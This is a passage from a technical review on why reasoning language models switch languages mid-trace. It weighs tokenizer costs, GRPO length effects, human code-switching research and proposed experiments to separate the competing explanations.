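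Researchers first studied these differences as a matter of fairness, because companies charge by the token. According to *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same content can take drastically different numbers of tokens in different languages. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia and colleagues, 2023) extended an earlier comparison of English and Japanese costs to 21 more languages.

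### Chinese compared with English

A YouTube video with more than 2.6 million views claimed that Chinese prompts use up to 40 per cent fewer tokens than English ones. To check this, Ren and colleagues counted the tokens in 23 descriptions of software bugs, in English and in Chinese translation. A ratio of Chinese to English tokens below 1 means that the Chinese version took fewer.

| Tokenizer | Chinese tokens divided by English tokens |
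|---|---|
| GLM (chatglm3-6b) | 0.923 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.064 |
| OpenAI's cl100k_base, used for GPT-4 | 1.150 |

Whether Chinese or English takes fewer tokens therefore depends on the tokenizer. For the Qwen family, which provides much of the evidence on language mixing, English takes only slightly fewer tokens than Chinese. The differences may be larger in ordinary text, because bug reports contain a lot of code, which is the same in both versions and brings the ratios closer to 1.

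Ren and colleagues also had three models try to fix bugs. They report that MiniMax-2.7 used 1.28 times as many tokens per task with Chinese prompts, GPT-5.4-mini 1.09 times and GLM-5 0.98 times. These ratios seem to result from an arithmetical error. They match the ratios between the numbers of tasks counted in the two languages (50/39, 50/46 and 48/49), and multiplying each model's average by the number of tasks gives the same total for both languages. The ratios are therefore not evidence about whether Chinese takes more tokens.

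The differences are larger for other languages. In a companion study, Arimbur and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tokenizer uses 1.57 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and 13.7 times as many for Santali. A model with this tokenizer could save many tokens by reasoning in English about a Hindi question.

### Whether training favours shorter responses

An outcome-only reward is the same for a short right answer as for a long one. A preference for short text could still enter through the way GRPO averages over tokens. Leaving out the limits on each update, the original method increases

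$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i$$

where |*o*| is the number of tokens in a response, *A* is its advantage, and ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. Because of the division by |*o*|, each token in a right answer of 1,000 tokens gets twice the push of a token in a right answer of 2,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, conclude that GRPO favours brevity among right answers. Among wrong answers it favours length, because the same division spreads the punishment of a long response more thinly.

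The two effects can cancel out. Suppose that a model's Chinese traces become half as long when they contain English, but that traces of both kinds are right half the time:

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Push per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| With English, right | 1,000 | +1 | +0.0010 |
| With English, wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.0010 |
| Chinese only, right | 2,000 | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Chinese only, wrong | 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 |

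The right answers raise the probability of English strongly, but the wrong ones lower it just as much, so the shorter style gains nothing. The same is true at other success rates, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Dividing by length therefore doesn't create a preference for a language that needs fewer tokens, assuming that right and wrong responses in the same style are equally long. But if responses with English are right more often, training already favours them, and their shorter length strengthens that effect.

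The cancellation also requires training on wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that GRPO tends to favour shorter responses when training uses only right answers, and longer responses when it uses only wrong answers.

In practice, the division seems to lengthen responses overall. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. With ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was rising more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the tests. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers were longer than right ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO, although harder problems could produce the same pattern.

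GRPO could then increase mixing for the opposite of the proposed reason, because longer traces give the model more chances to switch languages. Comparing the languages in traces from GRPO and Dr. GRPO would test this, but Liu and colleagues did not count the languages.

The effect extends beyond GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization, an older method whose published formula doesn't include it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven newer methods besides Dr. GRPO that have dropped the division. Dr. GRPO's corrections, which include dropping it, make the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). If the division were necessary for language mixing, models trained without it should not mix languages.

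### Token limits and length penalties

A limit on response length creates a more direct incentive to use a language that needs fewer tokens, because a response cut off before its answer receives no reward. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens and reasoning in English shortens every trace by 20 per cent. Traces that would have taken between 8,000 and 10,000 tokens now finish. If 15 per cent of traces are in that range and two-thirds of those reach the right answer, the success rate rises by 10 percentage points. Borrowing a few words would have almost no effect, since it would help only traces that were a few tokens over the limit.

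This could contribute to the whole trace changing language, as in the experiment by Li, Li and colleagues, where responses in languages other than English more often hit the length limit or got stuck in a loop. But in MAI-Thinking-1's traces, foreign tokens appeared as Microsoft AI raised the limit and the traces grew. If tight limits caused the mixing, it should have been most common at the start, when the limit was lowest, unless the traces grew faster than the limit.

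Developers can also subtract a penalty for length from the reward:

$$R = C - \lambda\,|o|$$

Here *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the penalty per token. If λ is 0.0001, a right answer gets a reward of 0.8 if it takes 2,000 tokens and 0.85 if it takes 1,500. When every response in a group is right, GRPO's scaling turns even this small difference into a full-sized advantage, as it does with a language reward. A penalty like this would therefore favor a language that uses fewer tokens even if the language made no difference to accuracy.

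Mixing does not depend on such a penalty, however. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages without one, while its responses grew steadily longer during training.

### Whole traces in another language

Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025), in *EfficientXLang*, measured how many tokens models save by reasoning in a language other than English. They gave DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B mathematics problems in English, told them to reason in one of eight languages, and asked for the answer in English. They collected 16 responses for each problem.

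The results for R1 are the most reliable, because at least 90 per cent of its traces were in the requested language. The token counts below are averages over four sets of problems. The last column gives the accuracy of traces in the requested language on AIME 2025, the hardest set.

| Language of the trace | Average tokens | Saving compared with English | Right answers, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
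| English | 3,816 | – | 66% |
| Russian | 3,276 | 14% | 60% |
| Chinese | 3,009 | 21% | 55% |
| Spanish | 2,677 | 30% | 55% |
| Arabic | 2,738 | 28% | 53% |
| Hindi | 3,521 | 8% | 50% |
| Turkish | 3,498 | 8% | 50% |
| Korean | 2,140 | 44% | 46% |

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that reasoning in languages other than English saves tokens while preserving accuracy. This is true of R1 on MATH500, where its accuracy was 74 or 75 per cent in every language. On AIME 2025, every language that used fewer tokens than English was also less accurate, so a reward for correct answers would have favoured English even though its traces were longer.

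The savings come mainly from the traces containing less text, not from the tokenizer. Ahuja and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate the non-English traces into English, and they report that the translations were still shorter than the traces R1 had written in English. Translation may have removed some repetition, but the Hindi result supports the same conclusion. If Hindi takes 1.57 times as many tokens as English with R1's tokenizer, as it does with GPT-4o's, a Hindi trace with 92 per cent as many tokens as the English one contains about 59 per cent as much text. The true difference is smaller, because formulas take the same number of tokens in both languages.

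The model wrote less in Chinese. When Qwen3 simplified √242 in English, it found 11√2, squared the result to check it, and then tried factoring 242 in a different order. In Chinese, it went through the factors once and stopped. This kind of saving requires the model to reason differently, so replacing one word mid-sentence would not produce it.

QwQ-32B appeared to save even more tokens, 90 per cent in Korean and 88 per cent in Spanish, but only about 6 per cent of its traces were in the requested language in each case. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how many tokens reasoning in Korean or Spanish takes. In Chinese, where 80 per cent of the traces were in the requested language, the saving was 21 per cent.

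These savings don't explain most language mixing. R1 used fewer tokens in Chinese than in English, so if saving tokens caused the switching, R1 should switch from English into Chinese. But in Li and colleagues' count, R1 switched only on Chinese problems.

Some other models use fewer tokens in English. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) compared reasoning in 43 languages and found that Claude consistently used the fewest tokens in English. Questions that took more tokens to read also led to longer reasoning. Thai took 2.22 times as many tokens as English, and accuracy was 5.1 percentage points lower. Switching from Thai to English would give such a model both fewer tokens and more right answers, so it would be hard to tell which of these benefits had led training to favor the switch.

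### Whether switches save tokens

Li and colleagues report how many tokens QwQ-32B-Preview used for the same problems in Chinese and in English:

| Problems | Chinese question | English question | Chinese compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 2,093 | 2,224 | 6% fewer |
| Chinese college entrance examination | 1,517 | 2,474 | 39% fewer |
| AIME 2024 | 11,095 | 6,742 | 65% more |

Neither language consistently uses fewer tokens. On MATH500, where the model switched almost only on Chinese problems, the Chinese questions already led to slightly shorter responses. The 131-token difference could easily be chance, since individual response lengths varied by thousands of tokens. On the examination problems, Chinese used far fewer tokens, yet the model still tended to switch into English.

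The AIME 2024 results fit the account better, but the test has only 30 problems. At least one Chinese response reached 32,768 tokens, and if about five responses were that long instead of ordinary length, they would explain the whole token gap between Chinese and English. The model also solved five fewer problems in Chinese than in English, so the extra tokens may come more from failed attempts than from Chinese text needing more tokens.

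These averages are grouped by the language of the question, not the language of the trace. Many responses to Chinese questions contained English, which might have shortened them. In another comparison by Li and colleagues, nine of the ten models also wrote less for Chinese questions, including several that rarely mixed languages, but the researchers cut those responses off at 4,096 tokens.

The best example of a switch that saves tokens is "undefined", which takes one token fewer than the Chinese alternatives 无意义 and 未定义. Li and colleagues also attribute the choice to precision, since 无意义 can mean "meaningless" and 未定义 can suggest that nobody has defined something yet.

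QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 7.22 switches per Chinese problem on MATH500, which is between three and four switches into English and back. If each of these round trips saved one token, the total saving would be less than 0.2 per cent of the average response. To influence training, that saving would have to be detectable among responses whose lengths differ by thousands of tokens.

Other switches probably saved no tokens. Ordinary tokenizers do not let a token extend across a space, so "wait a minute" takes at least three tokens. The Chinese equivalent, 等一下, is three common characters and probably takes no more than three. In an English trace, the same model wrote 相似 instead of "similar" before the word "triangles". A word as common as "similar" is almost certainly a single token, so 相似 could not have used fewer.

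The pattern across languages doesn't fit the token-cost explanation either. Wang and colleagues found that R1 mixed languages more on French puzzles than on Hindi ones. If token cost drove the mixing, we would expect the opposite, provided that DeepSeek's tokenizer, like GPT-4o's, needs fewer tokens for major European languages than for Hindi.

A proper test of whether token count affects switching would examine individual switches. For each one, researchers would write the same content in the language the model had left and count the tokens in both versions with the model's own tokenizer. For comparison, they would also need cases where the model could have switched to a shorter foreign expression but did not. If token count affects switching, the model should be more likely to switch when doing so saves more tokens, and it should switch from English to Chinese for expressions that are shorter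 in Chinese. Researchers would need to analyze technical terms separately, because a term like "undefined" may be both shorter and more familiar to the model in English.

The test should also measure the length of the rest of the response, since a switch that adds a token could still lead to a shorter solution. Li and colleagues already have such data, because they finished responses with and without a switch at 11,986 positions in MATH500 problems and at the 2,670 in examination problems. In training their probe, they treated a switch as more likely to be helpful if leaving it out made the response substantially longer. They do not report how often that happened or how many tokens the switches saved on average.

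## Where people switch languages and where models do

Bilingual people also switch languages in the middle of a sentence. Linguists call this *code-switching* and have studied for decades where the switches occur. Li and colleagues argue that QwQ-32B-Preview's switches resemble human ones, and that the resemblance suggests how mixing languages could help a model reason. Human research might therefore help explain why a model switches at one word and not the next, which differences in token count between languages explain poorly.

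### Rules about where a switch can fall

In *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL*, the linguist Poplack (1980) analysed 66 hours of recordings of 20 Puerto Rican residents of East Harlem, New York, who switched between Spanish and English 1,835 times. One of the two rules she proposed, the *free morpheme constraint*, forbids a switch between a word stem and an ending that can't stand alone. Nobody in her recordings said anything like *eat-iendo*, which puts the Spanish equivalent of "-ing" on an English verb.

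The *equivalence constraint* is the tendency of people to switch only where the grammar of both languages allows the same word order. One speaker said "I told him that pa' que la trajera ligero" ("so that he would bring it fast"), switching before a clause that comes at that point in either language. The phrase "a car nuevo" breaks the constraint because the adjective follows the noun, as in Spanish but not in English. Another researcher tested an invented sentence that contained this phrase among other faults, and all 26 of his bilingual informants rejected it. Fewer than 1 per cent of the switches in Poplack's recordings broke the constraint, although some of the speakers were not fluent in both languages.

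Other linguists dispute how far these rules extend. In a well-known pair of examples that MacSwan (2021) repeats, "The students habían visto la película italiana" ("The students had seen the Italian film") is acceptable, but "The student had visto la película italiana" is not. English and Spanish both put "had" before "seen", so the equivalence constraint doesn't explain why the second sentence is unacceptable. Berk-Seligson (1986), in *Linguistic constraints on intrasentential code-switching*, studied speakers of Spanish and Hebrew and concluded that the constraint is not universal.

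In *The second decade (1973–1983)*, Poplack (2013) replied that most of the supposed counterexamples are single foreign words, which she regards as borrowings. A borrowed word follows the grammar of the sentence around it, even if the speaker uses it only once. She added that such words make up the vast majority of language mixing and that her 1980 paper had wrongly counted many of them as switches.

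In Carol Myers-Scotton's theory, one language, the *matrix language*, supplies the grammar of the sentence, and the other supplies words or phrases that fit into it. Spanish is the matrix language in "Salían en sus carros y en sus snowmobiles" ("They would go out in their cars and in their snowmobiles"), another sentence from East Harlem. This is true whether one calls "snowmobiles" a switch or a borrowing.

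### Words that prompt a switch

Grammar limits where people switch, but it doesn't explain why they switch at one permitted point and not at another. Michael Clyne proposed that some words act as triggers because they belong to both of a speaker's languages. In the invented Dutch-English sentence "Ik zag gisteren een film about two brothers" ("Yesterday I saw a film about two brothers"), "film" is a word in both languages, so it could trigger the switch to English.

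Broersma and de Bot (2006), in *Triggered codeswitching*, tested the idea on conversations between speakers of Dutch and Moroccan Arabic and found that switches were more common in utterances that contained a shared word. Clyne expected a trigger to affect only the words directly before and after it. Broersma and de Bot argued that it could also affect words further away, because in most models of speech production, speakers choose the language earlier, while they are selecting words.

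In a later experiment, Broersma (2011, *Triggered code-switching*) had Dutch-English bilinguals name pictures in the language indicated by a colour. They switched languages faster after a word that is similar in both. Because they had to switch when the colour changed, the result shows that a similar word makes switching easier, but not that it makes people want to switch.

A speaker may also switch because a word is missing or slow to come to mind. One person in East Harlem said "Las palabras heavy-duty, bien grandes, se me han olvidado" ("I've forgotten the really big, heavy-duty words"), using the English "heavy-duty" to describe the forgotten Spanish words. But missing words can't account for most of the switches Poplack recorded. Only 10 per cent were single nouns, and 96 per cent began without a false start, hesitation or long pause.

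Words may also be harder to find when they are hard to predict from the rest of the sentence. Calvillo and colleagues reported in 2020 that Chinese-English bilinguals switched languages at less predictable words when they wrote. Researchers measure predictability by *surprisal*, which is −log₂ *P* for a word with probability *P* in its context. If the Chinese word for "advisor" had a probability of 1/64 in the invented sentence 我明天要见我的 advisor ("I'm seeing my advisor tomorrow"), its surprisal would be 6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a word with a probability of 1/2.

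### Four patterns in one model

Li and colleagues describe four kinds of switch in QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning about mathematics:

| Pattern | Example | Translation | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single phrases | 因为除法会 undefined | because the division will be undefined | Precision, or fewer tokens |
| Technical terms | 我记得有 polynomial long division 这种方法 | I remember there's a method called polynomial long division | Limited capacity to store specialist terms in several languages |
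| Set formulas | wait a minute, 我需要确认一下这个结论 | wait a minute, I need to check this conclusion | Fine-tuning examples, or the model's own cues for checking |
| Complete switch when stuck | 或者,maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product | or maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product (continuing in English) | A fresh start, or cues from another language |

They call the first pattern the most common but don't report how many switches fit each pattern. The categories also overlap, since "undefined" is itself a technical term.

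The first two patterns look like the human habit of using whichever word is more precise or easier to find. The third closely resembles a pattern in East Harlem, where tags such as "you know" accounted for 412 of the 1,835 switches, 403 of them English tags in Spanish speech. Speakers who were stronger in Spanish particularly favoured these English tags. A tag can go almost anywhere in a sentence without breaking a grammar rule, so speakers need little knowledge of the other language to use one. The same is true of "wait a minute".

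The fourth pattern might be compared to students in a foreign-language class who return to their first language to solve a problem. Li and colleagues cite a study of such students, but only to support the general point that mixing languages can reduce people's mental effort. The comparison fits QwQ-32B-Preview only if the model reasons better in English than in Chinese. Its results don't establish this, because it did better on the Chinese exam problems when restricted to Chinese. Li and colleagues also note that it often failed to solve a problem even after switching completely.

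### The CORE corpus

Li and colleagues examined one model solving mathematics problems in two languages. Lin and Jurgens studied language mixing more broadly in their CORE corpus, which has 7,000 traces in 18 languages. The questions cover law, medicine, moral judgement and puzzles as well as mathematics.

To classify the switches, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash describe how each trace used its languages. They used software to group similar descriptions, then sorted the groups by hand with the help of research on human code-switching. In a human check of 100 cases, 85 per cent of Gemini's analyses were plausible. The resulting scheme has three parts:

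- **Function** is the purpose of the switch, such as translating the question, clarifying an ambiguous word, or keeping a word from the question untranslated.
- **Form** covers the direction and length of the switch, how often the language changes, and which language the model uses for technical terms, self-correction or remarks like "Hmm".
- **Coherence** covers whether the mixed text reads naturally (fluency), whether its words have the right meaning (accuracy), and whether terms stay in the same language.

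Models often switched languages to translate part of the question into a language with more training data, or to quote the question while reasoning in another language. Quotations made up only about 2 per cent of the switches by speakers in East Harlem. Unlike those speakers, a model always begins with a written question that it has to interpret.

In CORE, traces with more accurate switching were more likely to end in a right answer, while those with more fluent switching were less likely to. Dense switching, meaning frequent changes from one word to the next, had no significant effect. Lin and Jurgens then analysed a separate set of 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, in seven languages, none of them Chinese or English. In that set, responses with denser switching were more likely to be wrong. The last column below gives their coefficients as multipliers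 for the odds of a right answer. For accuracy, evenness, fluency and density, the multiplier is for an increase of one standard deviation.

| Feature of the response | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly in English rather than the prompt language | +0.43 | 1.54 |
| More accurate switching | +0.18 | 1.20 |
| More even mix of languages | +0.18 | 1.20 |
| Switch between the reasoning and the answer | +0.15 | 1.16 |
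| More fluent switching | −0.07 | 0.93 |
| Denser switching | −0.10 | 0.90 |

If a response had an even chance of being right, reasoning mostly in English would raise that chance to 61 per cent, and denser switching would lower it to about 48 per cent. A trace that is half in Hindi and half in English, with one switch in the middle, has an even mix without dense switching. The figures therefore suggest that long stretches in each language go with more correct answers than scattered single words, the most common kind of switch in QwQ-32B-Preview. But these are correlations, and a model that doesn't understand an Igbo question well may both switch often and get the answer wrong. Density may also matter differently in questions, since Winata and colleagues found that models did better on mixed-language questions with more frequent switches.

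Lin and Jurgens also fine-tuned the three models in several ways to change how they switched. Training them to translate ordinary sentences into English, with no reasoning, made the switching more accurate and less dense. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples, including mixed traces from a stronger model, produced almost no significant changes.

This suggests that translation ability affects how models switch, as we would expect if they sometimes have trouble finding a word. The result is only weak evidence against imitation, because each model was trained on just a million tokens of examples in each language, which may have been too few to change its behavior. The translation exercises also rewarded English output after non-English input. This may have directly taught the models to switch into English after the question, which the models did more often after the training.

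### One example, several explanations

Human-like switches are hard to interpret because models learn from human text. When QwQ-32B-Preview writes "polynomial long division" in a Chinese sentence, it could be copying Chinese documents that use English terms. The English term could also be easier for the model to produce than the Chinese one, as it is for a person who knows the English term better. Or reinforcement learning could have strengthened the English term because traces containing it more often ended in right answers. All three would produce the same sentence, so we can't tell which is right from its resemblance to human code-switching.

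In another trace, the model wrote 所以,最终答案是13535 ("So the final answer is 13535") and then added "Final Answer" in English. It had just used the Chinese expression, so it didn't switch for lack of one, and the repetition added tokens. The simplest explanation is that the model copied an answer format.

Complete switches are harder to explain by copying, because published solutions rarely include the moments when their writers got stuck. Selection doesn't easily explain them either, because they often didn't lead to a solution. They could still have spread if they occasionally worked, because GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard problem.

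### Differences from human switching

People adjust their language to their listeners. In a study by Poplack, a fluent bilingual speaker switched languages four times as often with someone from the same ethnic group as with an outsider. A reasoning trace has no listener, so social explanations of human switching don't apply to it.

Li and colleagues trained a network to place language switches. In one of their examples, it replaced the Chinese word for "elegant" with the English one in a sentence about looking for a more elegant method. The network had no audience, and it learned from how switches affected answers, not from social reactions. This counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that the switch avoided the awkwardness of calling one's own solution elegant, which can sound immodest in Chinese.

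The direction of switching also differs. Not counting tags, the East Harlem speakers switched into Spanish 650 times and into English 773 times, while QwQ-32B-Preview switched almost only on Chinese problems. The speakers who were stronger in Spanish switched almost entirely into English, their weaker language. Li and colleagues think English is the model's preferred language for reasoning, which would make its one-way switching different from that of these speakers.

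Models may also break the grammatical rules that people follow when switching languages. QwQ-32B-Preview's trace about polar coordinates contains the sentence r是点到原点的距离,which is 3,正确 ("*r* is the distance from the point to the origin, which is 3, correct"). Chinese relative clauses come before the noun, so an English one after a Chinese noun appears to violate the equivalence constraint. This is a mild case because the clause is an aside between commas, only loosely attached to the sentence.

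In the same trace, the model followed Chinese grammar when it wrote 这个表达式undefined, literally "this expression undefined". English needs "is" here, but Chinese does not use a verb before a simple description. On Poplack's later view, "undefined" is a borrowing, so the equivalence constraint doesn't apply to it. Two phrases from one trace cannot show how often models break the constraint. To compare models with people, researchers would have to separate borrowings from longer switches and count the violations among the longer ones.

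People and models differ most clearly in which languages they switch to. Lin and Jurgens found that Arabic, Hindi and Thai questions often led to traces mainly in Chinese. People mix languages that they share with those around them, and text that mixes Arabic with Chinese must be rare, so a model is unlikely to have learned this pattern by copying bilingual writers. A better explanation is that models tend to switch to a language in which they are stronger, since most of the models came from Chinese developers. This doesn't explain why those models used English for most other languages but not for these three.

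Fluency also seems to mean something different for models. In Poplack's account, smooth switching within a sentence is a sign of skill in both languages. The CORE traces for Burmese questions scored high for fluency but lower for accuracy: they read naturally but used some wrong words. However, a language model assigned these scores on a three-point scale, and its fluency ratings correlated only moderately (0.45) with those in a reference collection.

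### Testing trigger words on reasoning traces

Neither Li and colleagues nor Lin and Jurgens tested whether trigger words lead models to switch. In mathematics, the most likely triggers are symbols, function names and the names of mathematicians, because Chinese and English writers both use them. In the trace about polar coordinates, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the range of an angle in symbols and continued in English with "which π/2 satisfies". The formula may have made the English clause more likely.

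A first test would compare how often an English word follows a shared item with how often one follows an ordinary Chinese word. The researchers would need to match the two groups for subject and difficulty, because formulas and English technical terms tend to appear in the same passages. They should also measure the distance between the shared item and the English word. The effect should be limited to neighbouring words if Clyne was right about how triggers work, but it could extend over the whole clause if Broersma and de Bot's criticism applies to models.

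Researchers can also return a model to the same point and change one earlier word, which they cannot do with a person. They could replace *x* with 甲, a Chinese character that can label an unknown quantity, and measure how much the probability of an English word falls. The replacement would itself make the text unusual, so they would need to compare it with an equally unusual change that kept the Latin letter.

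If formulas do act as triggers, they could help explain why models switch mainly from Chinese into English. A Latin letter stands out from the surrounding Chinese text, but in an English trace it would not prompt a switch to Chinese. Formulas can't be the only trigger, though, because models also mixed languages on the knights-and-knaves puzzles, which need little notation.

A test of predictability would need a different measurement, the surprisal of the best Chinese word among Chinese words alone. At a switch, the Chinese word will often have a low probability because the English word has most of the probability. Suppose that the English word has a probability of 0.6, the best Chinese word 0.3 and all other Chinese words 0.1 together. The best Chinese word has a surprisal of 1.74 bits, which seems fairly high. Among Chinese words alone, its probability is 0.75 and its surprisal only 0.42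 bits, so it would be easy to predict if the model stayed in Chinese. If models switch for the reason that Calvillo and colleagues' result suggests, surprisal among Chinese words alone should be higher at switches than elsewhere.

Li and colleagues calculated the model's uncertainty between Chinese and English at each point and used it to choose where to force a switch. That uncertainty can be high even when the model has an obvious word in each language, so it doesn't measure difficulty in finding a word.

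The stock English phrases could also trigger switches. In one example the model wrote "maybe" and continued in Chinese, while in another it wrote "maybe" and stayed in English. Researchers could replace "maybe" with its Chinese equivalent at many such points and let the model finish each trace. If complete switches became much rarer, at least some of them would have started with a stock phrase rather than a decision to try the problem in another language.

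## Tests that would tell the explanations apart

A single example can settle little, as a QwQ-32B-Preview trace printed by Li and colleagues shows. The model has to convert 56 Drinkets into Trinkets, given that one Trinket is worth 4 Blinkets and 3 Blinkets are worth 7 Drinkets. It reasons in English for many lines, works out that a Trinket is worth 28/3 Drinkets, and divides 56 by 28/3 to get 6. It then writes its only Chinese sentence, 一致的结果是6 Trinkets ("the consistent result is 6 Trinkets").

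Nearly every explanation can account for this sentence. Pretraining included a lot of Chinese, so the model could draw on the words. An English pivot could not have produced them, but middle layers that sometimes favour Chinese could have. The phrase sounds like the end of a check in a worked solution, so the model may have copied it from Chinese examples. A reward for right answers would not have discouraged it. The sentence came too late to help find the answer, but selection could have strengthened it along with the habit of checking. The token-saving explanation fits worst, because the phrase probably takes about four tokens in either language.

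Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a Chinese token must have been the most probable one at that point in the trace, rather than an unlucky random draw.

A single trace is weak evidence because what matters is how much more probable one account makes it than another:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{trace})}{P(B \mid \text{trace})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{trace} \mid A)}{P(\text{trace} \mid B)}$$

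QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on 3 of 500 English problems. If we expected such a switch on 3 in 500 problems under selection and 2 in 500 under imitation, the Trinkets trace would raise the odds of selection over imitation by a factor of only 1.5. Changing how a model is trained can give much stronger evidence for one explanation over the other.

### What each account predicts

The table below assumes that the questions are in a language other than English, so mixing means English in the trace. The first row shows where English should appear under each explanation. The other rows show how the amount of English per token should change. Bold marks pairs of opposite predictions.

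| Change in training | Pretraining languages | Pivot language | Imitation | Permissive reward | Selection | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (where English appears) | Technical terms | Nouns and verbs at hard steps | Where the examples had it | Anywhere | Where it goes with right answers | Where it is shorter |
| More of the pretraining mathematics in English | More | More | Same | No fixed direction | More | Same |
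| Tokenizer that needs fewer tokens for the question's language | Same | Same | Same | No fixed direction | Same, unless the model also gets better at the language | Less |
| Fine-tuning examples without English, then reinforcement learning | Less, then back to the base model's rate | Less, then more at hard steps | **Less, and stays low** | Less, then differs from run to run | **Less, then more in every run** | Less, then more where English is shorter |
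| Language reward | Less | Less | Less | **Less, with the same accuracy** | **Less, with lower accuracy** | Less, with longer traces |
| Length penalty on right answers | Same | Same | Same | No fixed direction | **Towards the more accurate language** | **Towards the shorter language** |
| Harder problems, with that penalty | Same | More | Same | Differs more from run to run | **More** | **Less** |

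Changing the pretraining mix, the most obvious experiment, would not distinguish between three of the accounts. Adding more mathematics in English would make English more available, strengthen an English pivot and make English reasoning more accurate, and each of these effects should increase the amount of English in the traces.

Under every explanation, a reward for reasoning in one language should reduce mixing, so the useful measurement is accuracy. Accuracy should fall if training selected English because it helped, and stay the same if English persisted only because nothing penalized it. A small fall would still be ambiguous, because the language reward can compete with the accuracy reward and lower accuracy even if English didn't help.

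The length penalty can distinguish the selection explanation from the token-count explanation only if the language with shorter traces is also less accurate. For example, DeepSeek-R1's Chinese traces were generally shorter than its English ones but less accurate on AIME 2025.

If English spreads because it is shorter, it should spread fastest on easy problems, but if it spreads because it is more accurate, it should spread fastest on hard ones. This is because GRPO compares the responses in a group with each other. On easy problems, all the responses are often right, so a length penalty alone determines which ones training strengthens. On hard problems, right answers are rare, so correctness matters most.

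### Experiments that changed one thing

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 123 models with 54 tokenizers, keeping everything else the same. In every language, changing the tokenizer affected how well the model predicted text more than changing the random seed did, and languages with little training text were the most sensitive. This complicates the tokenizer test, because a tokenizer that encodes Russian in fewer tokens may also improve the model's Russian. Less English in the traces would then fit the selection explanation as well as the token-count one. A fair test needs two tokenizers that leave a model equally good at Russian but use different numbers of tokens for the same Russian text.

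*TokSuite* (2025) provides 14 models that have the same initial weights, architecture and training data, and differ only in their tokenizers. Researchers could give all 14 the same reinforcement learning and compare the traces.

Existing models allow a rougher comparison. Li, Li and colleagues found that with Qwen3's tokenizer, the same text takes 1.003 times as many tokens in Chinese as in English and 1.314 times as many in Russian, the highest ratio among their five non-English languages. The released Qwen3-4B kept reasoning in Russian but abandoned Spanish, French and Arabic. If token count determined the language, the model should have abandoned Russian first.

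Two studies controlled how languages were mixed in the pretraining text. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) compares models trained on separate English and second-language dialogues with models trained on text that changes language between or within sentences. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) uses four versions of one bilingual corpus that differ in how often and where the language changes. Together they vary the amount and position of mixing, which a test of the pretraining account requires. However, the second study used a corpus of 100 million tokens, about 150,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base's. A corpus that small could hardly teach a model to solve competition problems.

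An experiment on language mixing that uses a larger corpus should remove only the text that switches languages and keep the translations. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a corpus of 240 billion tokens in which 2 per cent of the text is bilingual. About 72 per cent of that bilingual text switches languages freely, mostly on shopping sites, forums and similar pages, and some of the rest is translations. According to the survey *A Two-Way Street* (2026), Shao and colleagues found that removing bilingual documents lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 56 per cent, and that the loss came from removing the translations rather than the text that switches.

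Removing all code-mixed text is difficult. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that drops a sentence when its code-mixing index is above 5, or roughly one foreign word in 20. A long Chinese sentence containing a single English word could still pass.

None of these pretraining studies trained a model to reason. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to models with known pretraining data, but tracked the format of the solutions instead of their language. Wang and colleagues studied finished reasoning models and left the role of training data and rewards to future work.

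More experiments have varied the language reward. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Llama-3.2-3B stopped reasoning in Ukrainian when it was rewarded only for correct answers. Adding a language reward kept its traces in Ukrainian, but its accuracy improved noticeably less. This result fits the selection explanation. The comparison by Li, Li and colleagues better fits the explanation that the reward merely permits switching, because their models were almost equally accurate with and without the language reward.

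In the largest comparison, *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on logic, mathematics and other puzzles in 11 languages. They gave some runs an extra reward for reasoning in English, and others for reasoning in the language of the question. On the training languages, the runs rewarded for English scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher, depending on the model. The difference was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

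Selection could act on that kind of difference, but the study does not show how strongly, because it compares separately trained models rather than responses to the same question. Every run also included a reward for one language or the other, so the study does not show which languages the models would have used without one.

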